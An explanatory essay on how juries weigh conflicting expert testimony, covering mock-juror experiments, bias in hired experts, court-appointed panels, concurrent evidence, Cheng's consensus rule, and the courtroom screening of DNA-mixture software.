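Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts in 2008, using a written trial about suspected child abuse. A psychologist for the defense described his research on how leading questions make children's answers less accurate. His study was sound in some versions of the trial and badly designed in others, for example because it lacked a control group. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the study's method, or an expert who did. The expert who discussed the method explained the flaws in the badly designed study but conceded that the sound one was valid.

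When the prosecution called an expert, mock jurors convicted more often and rated the defense psychologist as less credible and trustworthy. The increase in convictions did not depend on whether the prosecution's expert discussed the method or whether the defense study was sound. There was only one hint that her testimony made jurors more sensitive to the study's quality. Jurors who heard the method explained rated the sound study somewhat higher than the one without a control group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

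Under these conditions, an innocent defendant with a good expert could lose because the prosecution called someone to disagree, even if that person admitted under questioning that the study was valid.

Still, a juror who learns that a qualified scientist rejects a conclusion should normally become less sure of it. But by Goldman's ratio, the disagreement is evidence against the conclusion only if the prosecution would have had more trouble finding such a scientist if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

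In a 2009 follow-up, Levett and Kovera used a civil trial about a hostile work environment. The plaintiff's expert relied on a study of men who had watched sexualized advertisements, and the study either had a comparison group or lacked one. This time jurors showed some sensitivity to the study's quality, rating the evidence and the research lowest when the study was flawed and the opposing expert explained the flaw. But their verdicts favored the plaintiff less often whenever an opposing expert testified, whether the study was good or bad.

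The follow-up also suggests why. According to Scobie, jurors who heard one paid opposing expert thought the research was less generally accepted among scientists, and those who thought so were less convinced that the plaintiff had been harassed.

Levett's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005), reports the skepticism effect across three studies, including one with a murder trial. It probably overlaps with the 2009 paper, since both examine jurors' attitudes in a sexual harassment trial. The effect therefore probably rests on less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests.

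### When jurors did learn something

In 2015 Angela Jones and Kovera tested a visual aid for the opposing expert. Students read about a defense psychologist's study of how stress affects eyewitnesses. Some students read a flawed version, in which the people who ran the identification test knew which witnesses had been under high stress. Depending on the group, the prosecution called no expert, an expert who ignored this problem, one who explained it, or one who explained it with a flow chart showing what makes an experiment valid. With the chart, 71% of students correctly judged whether the study was valid. In the other groups, between 49% and 58% did, not much better than guessing.

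Explaining the method without a chart may still have helped a little, because students who heard an opposing expert rated the sound study higher than the biased one. But the soundness of the study did not affect their verdicts. Only 32% of the students convicted, so they may have thought the prosecution's case was weak regardless of their opinion of the psychologist.

The most encouraging result comes from a study with the roles reversed. In Eastwood and Caldwell's *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (2015), 155 mock jurors read about a sexual assault case in which a prosecution expert overstated how strongly a hair linked the defendant to the crime. In some versions, a defense expert explained that hair comparison is subjective, that hairs from different people can look alike, and that there are no accepted figures for how often they do. Jurors who read her testimony acquitted more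 often. The same warnings from a judge did not change verdicts.

The experiment had no version with a sound method, so it can't distinguish sensitization from skepticism. Scobie argues that this matters less than it seems, because when a whole method lacks validation, as many forensic methods do, jurors have no good version of it to recognize and are right to be skeptical of the method in general. This is a fair point about hair comparison, provided that jurors don't become equally suspicious of a well-tested DNA analysis, which would be a mistake.

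Deliberation may also help. In *Individual versus group decision making*, 192 students formed six-person juries and heard two experts disagree about whether PCBs cause cancer. One relied on a well-designed study of rats and the other on a study with no control group. For half the juries, cross-examination exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Those jurors at first rated both experts' credibility at about 4.5 out of 6, but after deliberating they rated the expert with the better study at 5.1 and the other at 3.5. When the lawyers attacked only credentials, fees and past testimony, the ratings after deliberation were 4.8 and 4.4.

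Trust in the better expert rose while trust in the other fell, so these jurors had not simply become suspicious of all experts. But every jury heard two experts, so the experiment cannot show how much the second one added. Also, the main flaw jurors had to spot was a missing control group, the kind of flaw they are most likely to recognize anyway.

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and a colleague recorded juries discussing two experts who disagreed about traces of explosive. The jurors debated both accounts without being confused by the conflict, and they made fewer errors about the evidence after deliberating. These experts disputed what the evidence meant, not whether the method was sound, and jurors may find that kind of disagreement easier to follow.

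Together, the experiments suggest that an opposing expert reliably lowers jurors' trust in the expert she opposes, but improves their judgment only when she explains a flaw very clearly and they have a good chance to think about it.

### How hiring widens a disagreement

Jurors may also misread two opposing experts because of how the experts are chosen. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, prosecutors and defense lawyers look for psychologists they expect to support them.

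Suppose that scientists' opinions on a question follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that each side asks n of them and hires the most favorable. The average distance between the hired expert and the field's mean, in standard deviations, is

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the field with an opinion below x. The factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 candidates are all less favorable than the one at x.

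| Scientists each side asks | Distance of each witness from the mean | Gap between the two witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

A scientist 1.54 standard deviations above the mean holds a more favorable view than about 94% of the field. Two scientists drawn at random would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so jurors see nearly three times as much disagreement when each side picks the most favorable of ten candidates.

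Suppose that epidemiologists' estimates of the solvent's relative risk for kidney cancer are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If each side asks ten epidemiologists and hires the one whose estimate helps it most, the plaintiff's witness will on average put the risk at 2.1 and the manufacturer's witness at 0.9. Jurors then hear one scientist testify that the solvent more than doubles the risk and another that it is harmless. Both witnesses may be sincere, but most of the field agrees with neither, and only about 11% of it puts the relative risk above 2.

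A similar problem arises with yes-or-no questions. If 95% of a field agrees on the answer, a lawyer who asks ten scientists has a 40% chance of finding at least one dissenter, and a lawyer who asks 50 has a 92% chance. When one expert then testifies for each side, the field looks evenly split in court.

Real lawyers don't always want the most extreme expert, because a judge may exclude that expert's testimony or a good cross-examination may discredit it. But they don't have to search at random either, because they can look up who has testified for their side before. The figures are therefore only an illustration, but the gap would widen in any field where opinions vary and lawyers can choose their experts.

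### Allegiance to the side that pays

Experts may also change their opinions once a party hires them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a survey of 109 experts who assess how likely sex offenders are to reoffend. Those who usually worked for the defense were more likely to favor ways of reporting a score that made the risk look as low as possible. They may have adapted to their clients, or defense lawyers may have hired them because they already reported scores that way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that studies of actual cases can't explain why experts are partisan.

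In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. They randomly assigned each expert to a side and led them to believe, falsely, that they were working for the prosecution or the defense.

According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a blog report on the experiment, the experts had two days of training and were paid $400 for a day of scoring. Each met a real lawyer for about 15 minutes. When he played the prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. When he played the defense lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. In both roles he hinted at more work to come.

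The experts scored four offenders with two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires judgments such as whether a person is superficially charming. On its 40-point scale, the prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on average than the defense's experts did. The Static-99R requires less judgment, and the difference between the two sides was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

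The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large means a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

For the three offenders whose checklist scores showed a clear effect, the two sides' experts differed by more than six points in the expected direction in over a quarter of the possible pairings. The blog report compares this with the 2% expected by chance, which seems too low because it allows for error in only one of the two scores. With error in both, chance would produce such a gap in about 8% of pairings, so the observed rate is still roughly three times the chance rate.

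Many experts showed no sign of bias, and scores varied widely within each side. For one offender, scores ranged from about 12 to 35 points among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defense's. The choice of expert could therefore matter more than which side hired her. If each side asked just two experts and hired the more favorable one, the gap between the sides would be 1.1 standard deviations, which is larger than even the largest allegiance effect.

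Murrie and colleagues argue that allegiance is probably stronger in real cases, where experts work with a lawyer for weeks or months. That seems likely, although an expert who expects cross-examination may also score more carefully. The researchers could not identify which experts were susceptible, and the experts tended to think others were. An expert's sincere assurance that she is objective is therefore weak evidence that she is.

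Allegiance can also change which evidence experts emphasize without changing their conclusions. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in an online experiment to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse for the defense, for the lawyers on the complainant's side, or for the court. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the allegation, but those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the complainant's side did. A structured method of comparing rival explanations did not remove this difference.

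Earlier experiments of this kind had conflicting results, and in one of them researchers failed to produce any allegiance. But if the finding holds up, jurors would struggle to notice the bias, because an expert could reach the same conclusion whichever side hired her and still give them a one-sided account of the evidence.

### The case for hired experts

The best reason to let each side hire experts is that each side then pays its experts to look for mistakes in the other's evidence. A neutral scientist has no comparable reason to spend three weeks on a study. One who reviewed the floor cleaner study might approve it after reading that the researcher assigned people at random and used a control group. The manufacturer's expert would ask for the floor plan, and would want to know who questioned the workers and what that person had been told, because her client could lose millions if she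 missed something. The plaintiff's expert would go through the manufacturer's own tests just as suspiciously.

The same motive leads experts to attack sound studies. The manufacturer would still pay for objections, and its expert would find some, since every study has limits. Jurors then have to separate the serious objections from the trivial ones, which they seem to do poorly. But they cannot take a flaw into account if nobody has found it, so the opposing expert's search is still useful.

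Opposing experts balance each other only if both sides can pay to search for them. Suppose the man with kidney cancer can afford to approach two epidemiologists and the manufacturer approaches twenty. On the same assumptions as before, his witness will on average put the relative risk at 1.7 and the manufacturer's will put it at 0.75. Jurors who split the difference would arrive at about 1.2, well below the field's average of 1.5. If both sides had searched equally hard, splitting the difference would have given the right answer on average.

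In criminal cases the prosecution usually has the advantage. Scobie notes that it has more money, more scientists and better access to training, and that it calls most of the experts. There are few good figures on how often defendants go to trial without an expert. The defense rarely had one in the wrongful convictions that Garrett and Neufeld studied, but such cases may be more likely than others to lack a defense expert.

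This imbalance also limits what the experiments can show about criminal trials. In Levett and Kovera's 2008 study and the flow chart study, a prosecution expert answered a defense expert, which is the less common arrangement. Defendants more often need an expert who can explain the limits of the prosecution's forensic evidence, as Eastwood and Caldwell tested. If such an expert merely makes jurors more skeptical, the harm is smaller, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

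In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state must give a defendant access to a psychiatrist if he can't afford one and his sanity will be a significant issue at trial. Courts have disagreed about how far this right extends to other kinds of experts, and it does not guarantee that the expert will be good.

Anthony Ray Hinton's case shows that the quality of an opposing expert matters. Alabama charged him with two murders in 1985, and its case depended on matching bullets to a revolver from his home. His lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert. Nobody better would work for that sum, so he hired a man he knew to be inadequate. The man testified that the revolver's barrel was too corroded for anyone to say with certainty whether it had fired a particular bullet, and that the bullets from the different crime scenes did not match one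 another. The prosecutor got him to admit that he had trouble using the microscope, and the jury convicted Hinton, who was sentenced to death. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyer's failure to learn that he could ask for more money was constitutionally deficient. The next year, after its own experts could not link the bullets to the gun, the state dropped the charges against Hinton, who had spent nearly 30 years in prison.

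## Experts chosen by the court, joint testimony and deference to consensus

When each side hires its own experts, jurors hear opinions that are further apart than those of most scientists in the field, and a party without money may have no competent expert to call. Courts and scholars have looked for alternatives, which differ in who chooses the experts and what jurors hear from them.

| Alternative | Who chooses the experts | What the decision-maker receives |
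|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge | A neutral opinion, usually next to those of the parties' experts |
| Joint testimony | The parties | A list of what the experts agree and disagree about, then a discussion |
| Consensus rule | The parties | Testimony about what scientists in the field believe |
| Aids to jurors | The parties | The usual testimony, with help in following it |

### When the judge appoints an expert

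Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint any willing expert, either one the judge chooses or one the parties agree on. The expert tells both sides what she has found. Either side may depose her, call her to testify and cross-examine her, and both may still call their own experts. In most civil cases, the parties pay her in shares set by the judge. The judge also decides whether the jurors may learn that the court appointed her.

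Judges seldom appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993) and found that only one in five had ever appointed an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, about half of them only once. Most judges thought an appointment could be helpful but saw it as a last resort for the rare case in which the parties' experts had left them with no basis for a decision. By the time a judge realizes an appointment is needed, the trial may be too close to find anyone. The judge may also not know whom to ask, and one of the parties may be unable to pay.

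Cheng notes that people have proposed court-appointed experts since the first cases with expert witnesses. He thinks the idea never caught on because American judges see their role as passive and lawyers fear losing control of the case.

Appointing an expert also brings back Brewer's regress, because a judge who cannot evaluate toxicology cannot easily tell who is a good toxicologist.

### The breast implant panels

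Courts tested the use of neutral experts most fully in the 1990s, when many thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them immune and connective tissue diseases, such as lupus.

In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones appointed four scientists to advise him in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare* (1996). After a hearing and their reports, he excluded the plaintiffs' testimony that implants caused the diseases at issue. Some of the scientific opinion in the case was less one-sided than his ruling. Cheng quotes an epidemiologist who attributed the opposing positions to "different, but legitimate interpretations". He also quotes one of the experts, Dr. Greenlick, who said that a scientist can report that there is not enough data yet, while a doctor has to decide what to do for the patient. A court, like a doctor, has to decide on whatever evidence exists.

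In the same year, Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal implant cases from across the country, appointed a national panel of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. A separate group had searched for candidates, so he did not have to judge the scientists' expertise himself. He asked the panel whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause these diseases. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answer. The second question is useful because it helps a court determine how much of the panel's opinion is the field's view and how much is the panel's own.

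The panel heard the parties' experts, and each member reviewed the research in his or her own field. In late 1998 it reported that the research did not show that implants cause these diseases. In 2000, Barbara Hulka, the panel's epidemiologist, and two colleagues published a combined analysis of the studies of patients. For all definite connective tissue diseases together, the relative risk was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.62 to 1.04, far below a doubling of the risk. For Sjögren's syndrome, which dries out the eyes and mouth, the interval ran from 0.65 to 3.11, so the studies could not rule out a doubling for that disease.

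Lawyers for both sides then questioned the panel members on video, so that juries in different places could watch the same testimony. The plaintiffs discovered that the rheumatologist had financial ties to one of the manufacturers while serving on the panel, and they asked Pointer to discard the report. He found no actual bias and refused.

The panel's report badly weakened the remaining claims, but its separate effect is hard to measure because large studies had pointed the same way since 1994 and a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999. The report also came late, after manufacturers had agreed in 1994 to a settlement of over $4 billion, which later collapsed because there were too many claims, and after Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. The panel took about two years and cost roughly $800,000. That is a small expense if it helps to resolve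 thousands of similar claims, but it is too expensive for a single case, such as a claim by one man with kidney cancer.

### How much jurors trust a neutral expert

The usual worry is that jurors will simply follow the court's expert, but experiments conflict on whether they do. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (1991), Nancy Brekke and colleagues used a simulated rape trial and did not find that mock jurors gave an expert more weight because the court had appointed her. In *Reaction of Mock Jurors to Testimony of a Court Appointed Expert* (2000), Cooper and Hall used a simulated civil trial and found that mock jurors mostly sided with the party the court's expert supported.

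Outcomes in real courts look more like the second result. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome had matched the appointed expert's advice, and it had in all but two of 58 cases. That figure covers decisions by judges as well as juries, and an expert who is right will tend to agree with the outcome even if nobody defers to her. But the rate of agreement is so high that a party the appointed expert opposes should expect to lose.

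The danger depends on how far a single neutral expert may be from the rest of the field. Suppose again that epidemiologists' estimates of the solvent's relative risk have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An expert drawn at random will on average be 0.32 away from the mean, much closer than hired experts at 2.1 and 0.9, who are each 0.6 away. But there is an 11% chance that she puts the risk above 2, and jurors would then hear a view that about nine in ten of her colleagues reject from the witness they trust most.

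A panel reduces this risk. The standard deviation of the average of four independent estimates is

0.4 / √4 = 0.2,

so the chance that the average is above 2 falls to 0.6%. This is a good reason to appoint several experts, or at least to ask one expert Pointer's second question. It works only if the experts reach their estimates independently, since averaging does nothing about a mistake that the whole field makes.

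Lawyers can cross-examine a court-appointed expert, but they would be attacking someone the judge chose. If the parties also decide that their own experts are no longer worth paying for, nobody will be looking for a flaw like the basement in the floor cleaner study. The judge should therefore appoint a neutral expert in addition to the parties' experts, not in place of them. Not telling jurors that the judge appointed the expert would reduce undue deference, but it would also remove a legitimate reason to trust her more than a hired witness.

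### Experts who testify together

Judges in Australia developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", and English courts later adopted it. The parties still choose the experts. In the solvent case, the two epidemiologists would exchange reports, meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. At trial they would take the oath and sit together while the judge led them through the disagreements one by one. They could respond to and question each other, and the lawyers could question them too.

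The joint statement may be the most valuable part. Suppose the two epidemiologists agree that the solvent harms the kidneys of rats, that seven studies of workers are relevant and that smoking also causes kidney cancer. They disagree only about whether the largest study measured smoking well enough. The court can then spend the day on that question, whereas with ordinary testimony it would hear that one expert puts the relative risk at 2.1 and the other at 0.9, and would have to work out why. The procedure also removes the distortion that limits Goldman's advice to watch how a debate goes, because the experts argue with each other instead of answering lawyers.

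Most people who have used joint testimony like it. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated it in 2005, and most participating tribunal members thought it made the experts' opinions easier to compare. Hazel Genn's 2012 interim report on a pilot in Manchester was also positive, though it covered only a handful of cases. Both evaluations relied on participants' opinions and did not compare decisions with a known right answer, so they can't show whether joint testimony makes courts more accurate. A judge may well prefer a pleasant discussion to a hostile cross-examination without learning more from it.

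Joint testimony could fail because a confident expert may talk a better but more timid one into concessions. It could also fail when both experts share a mistaken assumption, because they will list it among their points of agreement and the court will then have no reason to examine it. For example, if the prosecution and defense examiners in a 1985 case had both believed that bite marks could identify a suspect, they would have begun their joint statement by agreeing that the method works.

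The larger problem for American courts is that civil trials in England and Australia rarely have juries. If a judge chairs the experts' discussion, jurors might take her follow-up questions as a sign of which expert she believes. A milder version would be easier to use with juries. Hans reports that Shari Diamond has suggested having the opposing experts testify one right after the other. At present, jurors may have to compare testimony they heard days or even weeks apart.

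### Canada's duty of impartiality

The Australian and English procedures depend on experts who put their duty to the court above their duty to the client who pays them. Canada's Supreme Court made this duty a condition of admissibility in *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015). Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors after another firm, Grant Thornton, found problems with the auditors' work. The shareholders' expert was a partner in a different office of Grant Thornton, and the auditors argued that she could not be impartial about her own firm's findings.

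The court let her testify. It held that an expert must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that a judge should exclude one who is not. But an expert normally meets this low threshold by recognizing and accepting the duty, unless the other side shows a realistic concern that the expert can't fulfill it. Lesser doubts about the expert's independence affect how much weight the testimony gets, or the judge's later decision about whether it is worth hearing.

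This requirement screens the witness rather than the method. It would stop an expert who openly argues for her client, but a sincere bite-mark examiner would pass easily. It is also a weak test of bias, since the experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment who favored the side they thought had hired them would probably have accepted the duty in good faith.

### Asking jurors what scientists believe

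Cheng would keep the hired experts but change the question jurors answer. Under his proposed Rule 702A, a scientific fact would count as established if the relevant scientific community believes it. The epidemiologists in the solvent case would testify about whether epidemiologists in general think the solvent causes kidney cancer, rather than whether they think so themselves, and the jurors would decide which of them had described the field correctly.

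1. Judging a scientific question takes years of immersion in the subject, so neither jurors nor judges can learn to do it during a case.
2. People who can't judge a factual question should rely on whoever is most likely to be right about it.
3. That is the scientific community as a whole, since any one expert may be biased or incompetent, and the parties tend to pick experts with extreme views.
4. Finding out what a community believes takes no scientific judgment. Courts already hear witnesses describe a person's reputation in a community, and this is only slightly more specialized.
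5. Jurors should therefore decide what the scientific community believes and accept it as true.

Cheng illustrates the first step with *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), a lawsuit over a heart attack and a nicotine patch. Richard Posner, a judge and former law professor, upheld the exclusion of testimony from Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago. Cheng asks whether anybody would let Fozzard correct Posner on the law. This is slightly unfair to Posner, who complained among other things that Fozzard had not dealt with other possible causes of the heart attack. A layperson can sometimes notice that an expert has left out a reason, even without being able to supply it. But Posner also stated his own view of what wearing a patch for three days does to the arteries, and there Cheng's criticism seems right.

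Cheng's proposal resembles Frye, but under Frye a judge decides which methods the jury may hear about, and the jurors can then ignore the field's view. Under Cheng's rule, the jurors would determine what scientists believe about a fact and would have to accept that belief. When scientists are divided, a judge applying Frye excludes the evidence, which usually hurts the plaintiff. Cheng's rule would instead let the jury decide the question much as it does now, although Cheng thinks it should choose among the positions that scientists hold.

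American law already defers to expert consensus in some cases. In malpractice cases, jurors traditionally decide whether a doctor followed the custom of the profession, not whether the custom is sensible. In the 1940s a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was the father of a child even though blood tests had excluded him, since a man with type O blood and a woman with type A cannot have a child with type B. After the outcry, a model law on paternity provided that if all the experts conclude from the tests that a man is not the father, the court must accept that conclusion.

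### Can jurors recognize a consensus?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and critics have concentrated on it. Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, agrees that courts should defer to consensus but doubts that jurors can reliably identify one. He would keep a hearing at which the judge identifies the consensus and decides who may testify and how much weight the testimony should get. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, would also give this task to judges.

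Cheng replies that deciding whether a consensus exists only has to be easier than the question jurors face now. He says a consensus exists when reasonable experts, including those who think a position is wrong, agree that it represents their field. He distinguishes this from both unanimity and a bare majority. Jurors could rely on reports from bodies such as the National Research Council, systematic reviews of the medical literature, or a joint statement by two researchers who disagree. Lawyers can usually find a lone dissenter to testify, but under Cheng's rule that witness would have to admit under oath that most of her colleagues think she is wrong, or say something the other side can easily disprove.

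One of Cheng's own examples suggests that describing a consensus is harder than this. In a draft of the article, he lists as an established fact that an eyewitness's confidence is not correlated with reliability. Many psychologists used to say so, but in 2017 John Wixted and Gary Wells, two leading researchers on eyewitnesses, concluded that a witness's confidence at a properly conducted first identification is a good guide to accuracy. Cheng is a law professor who specializes in expert evidence and was still out of date about what the field believed, so jurors could be too.

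Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* objects that official statements often don't exist and are sometimes weak when they do, citing as an example the International Agency for Research on Cancer's 1997 decision to classify crystalline silica as a known human carcinogen. Official statements can also conflict. In 2015 the same agency called glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, probably carcinogenic to humans, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it was not likely to be. The international agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. A jury in a Roundup case could reasonably find that no consensus exists, and it would then have to decide the science itself, as it does today.

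The rule would also give a party facing an unfavorable consensus a reason to pay for the appearance of disagreement. A company might fund studies and articles for years before any trial, and would need only enough to persuade jurors that the field is divided.

### Questions about one person, and fields that are wrong

Scientists may have a view on whether a solvent causes kidney cancer, but they have none on whether it caused one man's cancer. Cheng suggests that jurors could ask what the field would probably conclude about the case, or find out which method the field accepts and defer to the expert who applied it. Both suggestions bring back much of the original difficulty. Two epidemiologists can apply the same accepted method and disagree about whether this man's smoking matters, and jurors would again have to choose between them. If scientists would decline to draw any conclusion about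 an individual, Cheng leaves the question to the jury. His rule could therefore settle whether the solvent causes kidney cancer without settling whether it caused this man's cancer, which is the question that decides the case.

A consensus can also be wrong. Cheng concedes that his rule would have rejected Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, for which they later won a Nobel Prize. But he seems right to argue that for every such theory there are many bad ones, and that jurors could not tell the good from the bad in two weeks.

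His answer about captured fields is less convincing. He concedes that under his rule, courts would have admitted handwriting, fingerprint and even bite-mark experts for decades, and would have disregarded the first serious critics of handwriting comparison in 1989. He still opposes an exception for fields that look obviously wrong, because people make too many exceptions. In research on predicting dangerousness, clinicians who could override a statistical formula did worse than the formula alone.

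A calculation shows when he is right. Suppose that jurors who may override a consensus do so in 60% of the cases where it is wrong, and by mistake in 10% of the cases where it is right. If the field is right 95% of the time, accuracy with overrides is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 88.5%,

which is worse than always deferring. If the field is right only half the time, the same jurors raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. Cheng's strict rule therefore suits epidemiology and would be a disaster for bite marks. Courts could tell many of these fields apart without judging the science, by asking whether anybody has tested the field's practitioners on cases with known answers.

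Cheng thinks that the 2009 and 2016 reports ended the consensus behind several forensic methods, because scientists outside those fields now dispute those methods. Whether these outsiders belong to the relevant community is a matter of judgment, which he would leave to courts case by case. Frye is so easy to manipulate because it requires the same choice. Even if the outsiders count, jurors are simply left to decide for themselves, and in the study by Koehler and colleagues they paid more attention to the examiner's experience than to whether anyone had tested the method.

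Some evidence suggests that people would accept the rule. Cheng cites a survey experiment by Branden Johnson and colleagues in which the majority view among scientists was one of the strongest influences on people's opinions about a disputed question. It influenced opinions about dark matter more than opinions about marijuana, so people seem to defer more on subjects they know less about. But the researchers told participants what scientists thought, whereas jurors would have to work it out from witnesses who disagree about it.

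### Notes, questions and tutorials

Courts can also make the jurors' task easier without changing the expert testimony. In 1993 the Arizona judge B. Michael Dann argued that jurors should be able to take notes and ask questions, and should hear the relevant law at the start of the trial. Arizona adopted many of his ideas. Hans, Dann and others later tested several aids in a mock trial about mitochondrial DNA. Notebooks and checklists helped, but taking notes and asking questions made no measurable difference. The trial lasted only an hour and had two experts, so jurors had little to remember. Hans says taking notes and asking questions have often helped in other studies.

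When jurors can ask questions, one juror can expose a flaw to all twelve, an advantage that a test of average understanding could miss. In the trial over the floor cleaner, a juror could do this by asking whether anybody had sat in the basement without the cleaner. In Arizona, the lawyers can object to a juror's question out of the jury's hearing, and the judge can refuse to ask it. According to the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the committee's proposed safeguards for such questions are to go into the new edition of the federal judges' Benchbook.

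A tutorial could teach jurors the background before the experts testify. Judges in patent cases routinely get one. The Federal Judicial Center made a video about the patent system that could serve the same purpose for jurors, and a small study found that it greatly increased people's knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that it presented the patent office's point of view and might bias jurors. The risk of bias would probably be greater with a tutorial on a disputed science, because jurors would be likely to assume that whatever the court showed them was neutral. A lesson on confounds or sample sizes that doesn't mention the case would be safer.

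### What instructions can do

Judges also instruct jurors on how to treat experts. The standard federal instructions tell them to judge an expert's testimony as they would any other witness's, and Oklahoma's add that jurors need not surrender their own judgment because of an expert's training. These instructions remind jurors that they may disbelieve an expert but give little guidance on when to do so.

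More specific instructions have had disappointing results. In Eastwood and Caldwell's experiment, the judge's warnings about hair comparison did not change verdicts. After *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey's courts began giving jurors detailed instructions on what research has found about eyewitness mistakes. Cheng praises the decision as an example of what his rule would do routinely. But when Athan Papailiou and colleagues tested the instructions on mock jurors in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (2015), the instructions made them less willing to convict whether the identification was strong or weak.

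## Screening the output of machines

Parties now also offer conclusions that come from software, and the rules for experts do not clearly cover them. Suppose a police technician uploads a picture from a security camera to a facial recognition program, which returns the defendant's name. At trial she can say which picture she uploaded and what the program returned, but she does not know how it compares faces or how often it is wrong.

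The judge would have to apply Rule 702 if a human examiner had compared the faces, or if an expert had used the program to form her own opinion. But the technician is only reporting what appeared on a screen, so the rule may not apply to her. The prosecution might not even have to call her, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a computer record with a written certificate. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the federal drafting committee, adds in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the hearsay rule probably doesn't help either. That rule exists so that the other side can cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

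That leaves the rules on authenticity, which require the prosecution only to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the program gives accurate results.

### How software weighs a DNA mixture

Courts have the most experience with probabilistic genotyping, in which software computes how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. An analyst can read the profile directly if a stain contains plenty of DNA from one person. With traces from three people, she often can't tell which variants belong together, and some may not show up at all. The program works through many possible combinations and reports a likelihood ratio,

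P(stain | suspect contributed) / P(stain | a stranger contributed instead),

which is the same kind of ratio that Goldman used for experts.

The answer depends on assumptions inside the program. Take a single marker, a place in the DNA where people differ. The victim has variants 12 and 14 there, the suspect has 15 and 17, and the stain shows 12, 14 and 15. Either the suspect's 17 failed to show up or a stranger left the 15. Let d be the chance that any one of this second person's variants fails to show, and suppose that 12, 14 and 15 each account for 10% of the variants in the population. If the victim's own variants always show, the ratio is

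d(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.04(1 − d) + 0.14d(1 − d)].

The terms in the denominator stand for strangers with two copies of 15, strangers with a 15 and one of the victim's variants, and strangers with a 15 and some other variant that failed to show. If d is 1%, the ratio is 0.19, so the marker favors the suspect by about 5 to 1. If d is 10%, the ratio is 1.5, so it counts slightly against him. The program multiplies such ratios over about twenty markers, so a modest difference in assumptions can produce an enormous difference in the result.

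William Thompson's *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) describes a federal prosecution in which two leading programs analyzed the same DNA evidence. Both results supported the view that the suspect had not left the DNA, by 24 to 1 with STRmix and by at least 1.2 million to 1 with TrueAllele. A juror who heard only one of these figures could not have known how different the other was.

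### Source code in New Jersey, acceptance in New York

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele against Corey Pickett, whom they accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers asked for the program's source code so their experts could look for mistakes. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, treats the code as a trade secret. It offered to let the experts inspect the code under conditions that included taking only handwritten notes and accepting a $1 million penalty for a leak.

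The appeals court ordered the prosecution to provide the code under a protective order. Without deciding whether TrueAllele worked, the judges held that the defense needed independent access to the code before a trial judge could decide that question fairly under Frye, which New Jersey still used in criminal cases.

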